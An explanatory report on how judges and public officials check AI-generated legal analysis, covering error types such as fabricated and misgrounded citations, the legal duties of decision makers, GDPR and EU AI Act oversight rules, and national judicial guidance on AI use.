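# Checking AI-generated analysis in judicial and administrative decisions: typical errors and the skills that catch them

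## How does AI-generated analysis reach judges and officials?

Judges and public officials have long relied on clerks to summarise files, lawyers to propose wording and junior staff to prepare first drafts. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) has done some of this work. The decision maker (the judge, tribunal member or public official legally responsible for a decision) may now have AI outputs to consider, which are text, summaries, scores or recommendations that an AI system produced. Checking an AI output means comparing it with the law and with the record, which is the evidence and documents properly before the decision maker in that case.

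Whoever signs a decision is responsible for checking it. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a South African appeal about two children's schooling, the court dealt with discrepancies in the cases an acting judge had cited. Judge Ingrid Opperman concluded that "[r]esponsibility for accuracy in all respects rests with the author" (quoted in Mawson, 2026, *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*).

### How a language model produces text

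Most AI-generated prose comes from a language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model receives a passage and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. After many billions of these adjustments, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. When a user asks a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply, the software picks a likely one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. Recent models also write out intermediate working before they answer, and they produce it in the same way.

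No step in this cycle looks anything up. Much of the output is still true, because true statements are common in the training text and developers reward correct answers. But legal citations have a very regular form (party names, a volume, a page, a year), so a model asked for a legal source to support a claim can produce a perfectly formed reference to a case that no court decided. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge's account of a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for one on the same question. The AI memo cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

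Retrieval, a search step that runs before the model writes, reduces this risk. Software turns the question into a query, searches a database of statutes and judgments, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input alongside the question. The model can then use these real documents when it writes its answer, and it usually links to them. The AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis, the two big US legal research services, can draw on those companies' case collections. Many general chatbots can now search the web as well.

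A search can still miss the case that matters, or return one that a higher court has since overruled. The model can also misstate what it retrieved, for example by presenting a passing remark as the holding, the point of law that the court had to decide to reach its result. Jaitley and colleagues write that access to real cases lets a legal research tool limit fake citations, but that errors such as a wrong summary of a holding are harder to eliminate.

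### The routes in

The most direct route is for the judge or official to query an AI tool. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African case from August 2026, a bank wanted to repossess a Mercedes over arrears of R98,204.30. The borrower argued that the bank had never credited some manual payments. Mawson reports that Judge Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile the borrower's payment records with the bank's ledger, found that the bank had credited the payments, and ordered the return of the car. The judge disclosed this in the judgment and added, "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate."

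Other judges use AI for larger tasks, usually because of the volume of cases. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, describes a São Paulo judge, Roberto Corcioli, who accepted a move to a civil court only because AI might make its enormous and repetitive caseload manageable. He built an AI workflow with the court's staff and insists that they check everything. In the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard uses AI for tasks up to the first drafts of orders. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the Jaitley survey, wrote 130 pages of findings in the ordinary way and then had an AI tool draft findings in the same case. From that one case, he estimates that the ten-month process could have taken two months, including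 checking.

Clerks and interns pass on AI-generated text that the judge or official may not recognise as such. In October 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a flawed opinion issued that June resulted from an intern's use of generative AI. Bloomberg Government also reports Goddard's warning to colleagues that some student externs learned to write with these tools and may assume that chambers allow them. Several judges in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues did not know whether their staff used AI. One judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did.

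AI-generated analysis also reaches judges through the parties' filings. In *Mavundla v MEC*, decided in South Africa in January 2025, an application for leave to appeal cited nine cases, and the judge could find only two of them. The candidate legal practitioner who had done the research denied using ChatGPT. AI text in filings is often harmless or even useful. *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (Law Times, 2026) reports that Joseph Kenkel, an Ontario judge, has found that people without lawyers present their cases much better with it. It is also becoming more common. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Such detectors make mistakes, so the trend is more reliable than either figure. In many courts a party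 may also submit a proposed order, a ready-made decision for the judge to sign. An invented case is more dangerous there than in a brief, because it can become part of the decision without having persuaded anyone.

Institutions also supply their own tools. Judges at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice can use a system named Logos to generate case reports and draft decisions. Bonin (2026), in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*, reports that the court plans to train them to use it. *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts. An agency can use the same kind of software to summarize an applicant's file or draft a letter refusing a benefit.

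Risk scores are older than AI-generated text. A risk score is a number or category, calculated from facts such as age and previous convictions, that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Pennsylvania judges receive one at sentencing from the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with judges across the state to describe their resistance to it. A score can rest on a wrong entry in someone's criminal history, and a judge cannot detect that error from the score alone.

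These routes can combine. For example, a lawyer might draft a brief with AI, a clerk might summarise it with another AI tool, and the summary might shape a draft opinion. The judge then reads polished prose that is three steps removed from any source.

### How common it is

The best figures on judges come from a December 2025 survey by Jaitley and colleagues, who randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 US federal judges and received 112 replies. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and only two (1.8%) used it to "make decisions".

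Those numbers are less certain than they look. When the survey asked about purposes instead of named tools, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools. Some may have forgotten a tool they rarely open, and others may not count an AI feature inside Westlaw as AI. The share of users is therefore between half and three-fifths, depending on the question, before allowing for sampling error. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) puts that error at about nine percentage points either way. Nearly four in five of the judges invited did not answer, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeal judges took part. Use by staff appears slightly higher, with 39.8% of judges reporting that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, though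 judges may not know about all such use.

A 2024 study by Brazil's National Council of Justice found that about half of judges and court staff had tried generative AI, according to Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juízes Brasileiros* (2026). In December 2026, Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reported from the council's latest data that use had risen sharply and that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it. A new manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges explains that judges do not have to tell the parties they used AI, although court systems must log the use internally (Queiroz, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, 2026). Brazilian litigants therefore often cannot tell whether AI helped to write a judgment.

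Two other sets of figures are weak evidence of how widespread the practice is. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that every judge in a study by the National Center for State Courts, a US court-support organisation, used generative AI, but the researchers had picked early adopters. Law Times reports that in a pilot at the Quebec Superior Court, which gave judges purpose-built tools and extensive training, 89% of participants wanted to keep using AI and 84% found it compatible with judging. Those percentages measure satisfaction, and satisfied judges may still have missed errors.

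The evidence is thinner for public officials because the available survey counts organisations, not people. *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) summarises Brazil's TIC Governo 2025 survey, which found AI in use at 59% of federal and state public bodies and 27% of municipal governments. The share was much higher in the judiciary (Camargo gives both 94% and 99%) than in the executive branch (34%), which takes most administrative decisions. Among the bodies that use AI, 39% use it to automate workflows, 35% to mine or analyse text and 31% to run predictive models. These figures do not measure how many officials sign decisions that rest on AI output.

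### What can be wrong with an output

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, sorts errors in AI-assisted legal drafting into two kinds. An error of commission is a false statement, as when a memo gives a filing deadline of 60 days but the statute allows 30. An error of omission leaves out something important, as when a case summary doesn't mention the only medical report in the applicant's favour.

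Fabrication and misgrounding are both errors of commission. Fabrication means inventing a source, quotation or fact, as with most of the cases cited in the *Mavundla* application. Misgrounding means citing a real source for something it does not support. For example, a memo might cite a genuine judgment for a right to an oral hearing when the judgment concerned only the deadline for requesting one. Fabrication is quick to expose because a search of a law database finds nothing, but someone has to read the case to catch misgrounding.

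AI-generated analysis can be checked once it is in writing, but the check has to use an independent source. The Law Society of South Africa's bulletin *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026) reports that the appellant's lawyers in *FJL v TGO* pointed to 11 discrepancies in the judgment under appeal, and that a senior law librarian confirmed them. In *Mavundla*, Judge Bezuidenhout entered one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT as an experiment. ChatGPT replied that the case existed and was relevant, and Mawson reports that both statements were false.

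Checking the claims and citations in an AI-generated memo does not reveal omissions. Suppose a memo on late appeals accurately describes four real judgments in which courts refused to hear a late appeal. It leaves out a fifth, from the court whose rulings bind this judge, that allows late appeals in exactly the circumstances of the case. Every sentence and citation in the memo will pass a check, and the fifth judgment will come to light only if somebody remembers it or searches the law again without the memo. Williams concludes that reviewing an output cannot reveal an omission "even in principle" and that the only remedy is to redo the work. But avoiding that work was the reason for using the tool. Williams also cites a New York judge who regards the neglect of controlling appellate authority as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

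The aim of checking is appropriate reliance, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong, case by case. An official who keeps an AI summary's correct chronology but strikes out its mistaken account of the eligibility rule has relied on it appropriately, while one who accepts or rejects every AI output has not. Williams points out that appropriate reliance is measured by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Researchers have measured both for decades in cockpits and clinics. Williams argues that existing studies of legal work measure how often particular tools fail, but not how severe the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to notice them.

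### Three questions for a checker

A checker can ask whether any statement in an AI output is true, whether it supports the legal conclusion, and whether this decision maker may rely on it. A statement can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a checker can test whether the reconciliation in *Absa Bank v Masina* is accurate by checking the arithmetic and comparing the payments with the ledger entries. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst whom Mawson interviewed, sees real value in this use of AI as long as the judge goes back to the original records and looks for what the AI left out and what it assumed. But even an accurate reconciliation shows only what the borrower paid and where the bank booked it. Whether the bank could end the contract and take the car depends on the contract and on credit law.

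A judge may not be allowed to rely on a statement even if it is accurate. For example, a chatbot might search the web and find an accurate, highly relevant news report that damages a witness, but neither party has put the report in evidence or had a chance to answer it. The source of the reasoning also matters. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, a South African law firm's commentary on *FJL v TGO*, quotes Opperman's statement that a judgment "must reflect the Judge's considered view". The firm infers that if the constitution requires the court itself to do the considering, a judgment is constitutionally suspect when someone or something else produced its reasoning, though judges remain free to use the technology for help. On that view, a judge who signs an AI draft could fail to meet this requirement even if every sentence in the draft is true.

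## What does the law expect of a decision maker who uses an AI output?

Courts mostly judge an AI-assisted decision by the rules they apply to any other decision. The details vary between countries, and between judges and officials, but six requirements, all older than AI, appear in most legal systems.

### Six requirements

The decision has to be the decision maker's own. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their fees without hearing or reading their evidence and arguments. The US Supreme Court held that "[t]he one who decides must hear", though it accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence first. By that standard, a caseworker may read an AI summary of a disability claim, but may not sign an AI recommendation to refuse the claim without considering it at all.

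The decision maker must also apply the right legal test. An asylum applicant in the United States needs a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) the Supreme Court explained that even a one-in-ten chance can be enough. If an AI memo instead uses the test of whether persecution is more likely than not, it may describe the applicant's history accurately and still lead to an unlawful refusal.

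Findings of fact must rest on the record. If an AI summary of an eviction file mentions a warning letter sent in March, but the file contains no such letter, a finding that the landlord warned the tenant has no evidence to support it. Many legal systems also restrict where a judge may look for facts. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct bars judges from investigating the facts of a case on their own, including online. A judge who asks a web-connected chatbot about a party could break that rule.

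Decision makers must weigh the matters that the law makes relevant and ignore the rest. In the leading Australian case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister granted land to Aboriginal claimants after reading a departmental brief. The brief left out a mining company's letters correcting an official report on how the grant would affect the company. The High Court held that the law required the minister to consider those corrections, even though the brief omitted them. A benefits official is in the same position when an AI summary leaves out an applicant's letter correcting her stated income. An official can also breach the law by considering something irrelevant, for example by relying on an AI draft that treats a parole applicant as less reliable because of the district where the applicant grew up.

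Parties must have a chance to answer material that counts against them. An AI tool might draft the refusal of a taxi licence and add a complaint from another driver's file. Even if the complaint does concern the applicant, the official has to put it to the applicant before deciding. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, call for all parties to have equal access to AI outputs. Seeing a risk score may not be enough to answer it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant could see his score but not how the vendor's secret formula weighed his answers. Wisconsin's Supreme Court still allowed use of the score at sentencing, provided that the judge received written warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive.

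Finally, the reasons given must be the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court set aside the addition of a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation, enforcement of voting rights law, appeared contrived. Language models make it easy to produce reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. An official who refuses a street-market permit because the quota is full, and then asks a model for a good justification, may receive two paragraphs on road safety. Even if every sentence were true, the applicant would be appealing against a reason that played no part in the refusal.

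### Where help becomes delegation

Two Latin American rulings applied the first requirement to judges who used chatbots. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, heard an appeal about an autistic boy whose health insurer would not waive the fees for his therapy. Padilla upheld the order in the boy's favour and included in his judgment four questions he had asked ChatGPT, with the answers. Among other things, he had asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from such fees and whether the court should grant the claim.

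Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process in the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It concluded that ChatGPT had not replaced Padilla, because he had already reached his decision and the reasons for it before he used the chatbot. The court still set out criteria for future use, including transparency, human control and verification of outputs, and ordered the council that administers the judiciary to issue guidance.

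That reasoning depends heavily on the order of events, which a reader of a judgment usually cannot verify. Padilla had to decide whether to grant the claim. If he had put that question to the AI first and then written up its answer, the printed text might have looked much the same.

In Argentina, by contrast, an appeal chamber annulled a robbery conviction in October 2025 on its own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. The judgment, issued earlier that year by a judge in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, included a sentence offering point IV in re-edited form, "ready to copy and paste", which the judge had evidently copied from a chatbot's reply. The chamber could not tell whether the AI had only polished the wording or had also assessed the evidence, so it could not follow the judge's own reasoning to the verdict.

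The judge in Esquel may well have relied on AI no more than Padilla did. But Padilla had set out his own legal grounds and shown what he asked, so the court reviewing his decision had something to examine, while the Chubut chamber had only one stray sentence to examine. The practical lesson for a judge who uses AI in drafting is to keep records, such as notes, prompts and earlier drafts, that show who did the reasoning.

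Officials face a similar problem, and an Australian tax case shows that the rule does not always protect the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template system, and the software produced a letter. The letter appeared to waive the interest on a large debt if the taxpayer paid a lump sum by a deadline, and he paid. Two of the three appeal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation, and worried that agencies could disown their own letters.

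### What counts as human involvement under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) draws a similar distinction. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A refusal of housing benefit would qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A separate directive sets a comparable rule for criminal justice authorities.

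Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, having a person sign an automated decision is not enough to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result does not meet this standard.

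In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused one applicant credit after receiving her score, and SCHUFA declined to tell her how it had weighted her data. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would have been unable to.

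The same logic probably applies to public bodies. If a benefits office refuses nearly everyone whom a fraud model marks as high risk, the model's score may be the decision in law, even if an officer signs the refusal. A memo on what a statute means is different, because it does not process anyone's personal data to judge them. How much reliance counts as "strongly" remains unsettled. The court gave no percentage, and a low override rate is ambiguous, since officers might agree with a tool because it is usually right or because they have stopped checking. A reviewing court would want to see some cases in which the officer departed from the score, and the reasons for doing so.

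### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. CEPEJ points out that the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The high-risk category also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, but it excludes purely administrative aids, such as software that removes names from judgments.

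Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for evidence against it
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
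- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the court or agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles require the conditions for oversight but don't require a judge to check each citation, and experiments have often shown that reviewers can still miss errors under those conditions. The CEPEJ guidelines go further in protecting judges from pressure to accept AI suggestions. They would let judges opt out of suggestions altogether, or depart from one without having to justify it. If rejecting a suggestion took an extra page of writing and accepting it took a click, a busy judge would have a reason to accept it that has nothing to do with the case.

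These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for the judicial and benefits systems described here, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Article 14 does not apply to these systems until then, but Article 22 of the GDPR is already binding.

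A gap in coverage may remain even after that date, because a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. A research tool sold to courts is clearly covered, but a general chatbot that a judge uses may not be. However, an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

### What judicial guidance requires

Guidance written for judges is more concrete. The judiciaries compared here agree that judges may not hand over the decision and are responsible for everything in it. For England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and requires them always to read the underlying documents. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated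 October 9, 2026, supplements that guidance. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's central rule, that a judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. Scottish Legal News, in *England* (2026), adds that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

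The same statement limits judges to approved tools with web access disabled. New York's courts also restrict their judges and staff to approved tools. Disabling web access reduces the risk that facts from outside the record enter a case, but the tool then cannot look up a recent judgment online, so the judge has to find it elsewhere.

The documents differ most visibly on legal research. The English guidance does not recommend using AI for it. Judges may use AI to remind themselves of material they would recognise as correct, but it is a poor way to find new material that they cannot verify independently. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, permits AI "as an aid to legal research" in its guidelines of May 14, 2026, but only if the court has approved the tool. The two positions are closer than they look, because the English judiciary's main worry is public chatbots that do not answer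 from authoritative databases.

The English list of tasks not recommended also includes legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. That judgment concerned the chatbots of October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The duty to read the underlying documents will not become outdated in the same way, because it does not depend on how good the model is.

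Canada's approach has changed most. The first edition of the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), opened with a ban on delegating judicial decisions. The second edition, published on October 20, 2026, encourages judges to use AI and has an appendix with examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). Quebec's courts had issued stricter joint guidelines a month earlier. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (CFJC Today, 2026) reports that these allow judges to use AI to find information within specified sources but forbid them to treat it as a source of legal authority. Dmitry Shniger, a lawyer quoted in *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what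 not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), objects that the guidelines list prohibitions without teaching proper use.

Rules on using AI for drafting range from a near-total ban to permission for supervised first drafts. New South Wales has prohibited generative AI even for proofreading judgments since November 2024, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. Victoria allows proofreading and bans generative AI for "judicial decision-making", but does not define where drafting reasons becomes deciding. Quebec's courts draw that line by allowing judges to use AI to revise, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to draft the legal reasoning or the findings on disputed facts. CEPEJ is the most permissive. It would let AI propose drafts for a judge to analyse and approve, but only in highly standardised procedures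 with settled case law, and only as the last stage of a gradual rollout.

Quebec's rule is easier to apply than Victoria's because it follows the order of work. Its weakness is that rephrasing can change meaning. An editing tool could change "the witness did not establish the date" to "the witness was unreliable about the date", which adds a finding on credibility.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wrote its guidelines for judiciaries everywhere, so they are more general. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that UNESCO launched them in London on December 4, 2025, with 15 principles and separate recommendations for judicial organisations and individual judges. Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts* reports that the guidelines accept AI as support but reject any delegation of judicial functions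 and any "decisive influence" of automated systems over decisions. Read strictly, the ban on decisive influence goes further than the ban on delegation, because it would also cover an AI research memo that finds the controlling precedent, even though the judge should not ignore that precedent.

### Should judges have to disclose AI use?

In England and Wales, judges have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the 2025 guidance applies this to AI use. Under Canada's new guidelines, individual judges have no such duty either but, as Mach reports, each court is expected to be open about which tools it uses, what they do and how it has evaluated them. Victoria's guidelines contain no duty to tell the parties about AI use, but they advise judges to give staff clear directions on how much AI use the staff must disclose to the judge.

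Other bodies want disclosure in the case itself. The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes Colombia's rule that judges and staff must disclose whether they used AI in a decision, how they used it, and with which tools. It also quotes the May 2025 draft of UNESCO's guidelines, which told judges to disclose AI-drafted text and mark it with quotation marks and a citation. Paraguay's Supreme Court requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. California asks judges only to consider disclosure, and only for AI-generated content they provide to the public.

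The main argument for disclosure is that parties cannot challenge what they do not know about. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation without knowing who wrote it, but a lawyer who knows that AI summarised the evidence also knows to check for any document the summary left out. Disclosure also helps appeal courts. In Chubut, a record of the prompts might have shown that the AI had changed only the wording. Supporters also expect disclosure to build public trust, which the commission regards as important because distrust of AI is high in Australia.

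Opponents reply that judges have never had to report what their clerks contributed. The Canadian guidelines make the same comparison, and also compare AI to translation software and spelling checkers. On this view, a judge who takes full responsibility for a judgment owes the parties good reasons, but not an account of how those reasons were written. A duty would also be hard to define now that legal databases and word processors contain AI features, and a label at the foot of a judgment does not show whether anyone checked the output. A duty may also lead some judges to hide their use of AI or avoid it altogether. Judges told the Victorian commission that they worried about their privacy and reputation if their prompts became known.

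Both sides argue more from principle and analogy than from evidence of how disclosure affects error rates. The comparison with clerks is persuasive for proofreading and for finding cases that the judge then reads. It is weaker where AI text goes into the reasons, because a clerk can later explain how a paragraph was written, while a model's account of its own work may be invented. It does not justify nondisclosure when an output introduces a fact from outside the record, because a clerk could not pass such a fact to the judge without the parties being told either. The parties need to know about the fact while they can still respond, so a note in the finished judgment comes too late.

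## How do AI outputs get the law wrong?

Some legal errors in an AI output are much easier to spot than others. A quick search exposes an invented case. A real case that a higher court has since overruled is harder to catch because its citation can be entirely accurate. When the output omits a relevant case, the reader has no citation to check.

### Errors in the citation

A US case citation contains several facts. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the parties' names are followed by the volume (997), the series of law reports (F.2d), the page where the case starts (762), the page that supports the point (767, which lawyers call the pincite), and the court and year. Any of these can be wrong, and so can the surrounding text. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used real US court filings to sort such errors into five types.

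The easiest error to find is a citation to a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal lawsuit in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, now calls *Mata* "the easy case" because wholesale invention is easy to catch.

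Invented cases can also reach people who only meant to run a web search. According to an extract in guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer during an internet search. Looking up the name usually exposes such a case, but courts now write about fake cases, so a fake name can turn up in a genuine judgment. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis is adding a notice to these judgments, warning of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

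Sometimes the name and the reference in a citation belong to two different cases. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, supposedly a Pennsylvania decision, under the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. A checker who clicks the link and sees a real judgment may not read the name at the top.

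A wrong page reference leads to the right case but the wrong passage. People make this mistake too. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, written before ChatGPT existed, cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68. Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation slips in briefs from that period, including misspelt names and swapped digits, so a small slip is weak evidence that anyone used AI. It still takes the reader time to sort out, and some courts refuse to spend that time. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, an Ohio federal court warned a lawyer who had given no page references that it would disregard citations without them.

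Altered quotations are harder to notice because they often sound right. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) as recognising courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". *Chambers* is a real Supreme Court decision that concerns the power to punish bad faith, but it does not contain those words. An altered quotation can keep the original meaning, as when a model replaces "carve-outs" with "exclusions", but it can also misstate the law, for example by turning a judge's "may" into "must".

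The last type in the taxonomy is misstated content, or misgrounding in the sense used earlier, where a real case does not support the claim. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer wrote that the Pennsylvania court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had stressed that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is real, but it contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a case like this passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a case is still good law. Skimming the case may even reassure the reader, because it concerns a related area.

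Courts seem to be meeting more of these subtle errors. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. These errors are also easy to correct badly. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing were not real, then submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally.

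Misstatements also vary in how hard they are to spot. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, had a language model write 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court, three-quarters of them wrong or unsupported. Some of the false claims reversed the result or changed "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". Others added a plausible detail that the judgment never mentions, such as the length of a sentence. Language models that checked the claims against the full judgments had more trouble detecting missing support than contradictions. Human readers probably do too, though the study did not test them, because they can stop at the first passage that contradicts a claim but must read the whole judgment to confirm that nothing supports it.

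### Errors that a citation check passes

An AI-generated memo can give the judge the wrong law even after a clerk confirms that a cited case exists, that its name, number and page agree, and that the quotation is exact.

The case an AI cites may come from another jurisdiction. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a California trial court's order cited as binding law in a housing dispute in British Columbia. The order is genuine, but no Canadian tribunal has to follow it. The mistake is harder to spot within one country, because neighbouring states often use the same legal terms but set different deadlines and exceptions.

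AI outputs may also rely on law that has since changed. If a user asks whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) still controls constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions, a model might say yes and describe the test accurately, even though the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote this example by hand, but they note that it mirrors failures found in audits of AI research tools. The mistake is probably more likely because large collections of legal text still contain three decades of judgments that apply *Casey*.

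AI outputs can also quote a judgment accurately but misstate the legal status of the quoted words. In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, two judges held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision, and Duncan Kerr dissented. A memo could quote Kerr exactly and cite the right page, but present the passage as the court's view that the concept of a decision must adapt to automation. The law would then be the opposite of what the memo claims. Remarks in passing are harder to spot than dissents because they appear in the majority's own reasons. For example, a court that rejects an appeal as two months late might add that an email would have been a valid way to file it. If the appellant never sent an email, the court did not have to decide that point, and a later judge is usually free to disagree.

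An AI draft can also apply a rule from the wrong stage of a case. When a US defendant asks a court to dismiss a claim at the outset, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. By the end of a trial, the plaintiff must have proved those facts. An AI draft of a final judgment that relies on a genuine precedent for "the court must accept the plaintiff's allegations" would excuse the plaintiff from proving them.

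Some of the most damaging mistakes come from missing an exception to a rule. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who believes the model might give up on day 35, and an official who relies on the same answer might reject a valid appeal as late.

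The hardest error to see is the omission of a controlling case. The New York judge whom Williams cites calls one version of this error "jurisdictional slippage", in which a filing relies on other authority and ignores the state appeal court whose rulings bind the judge.

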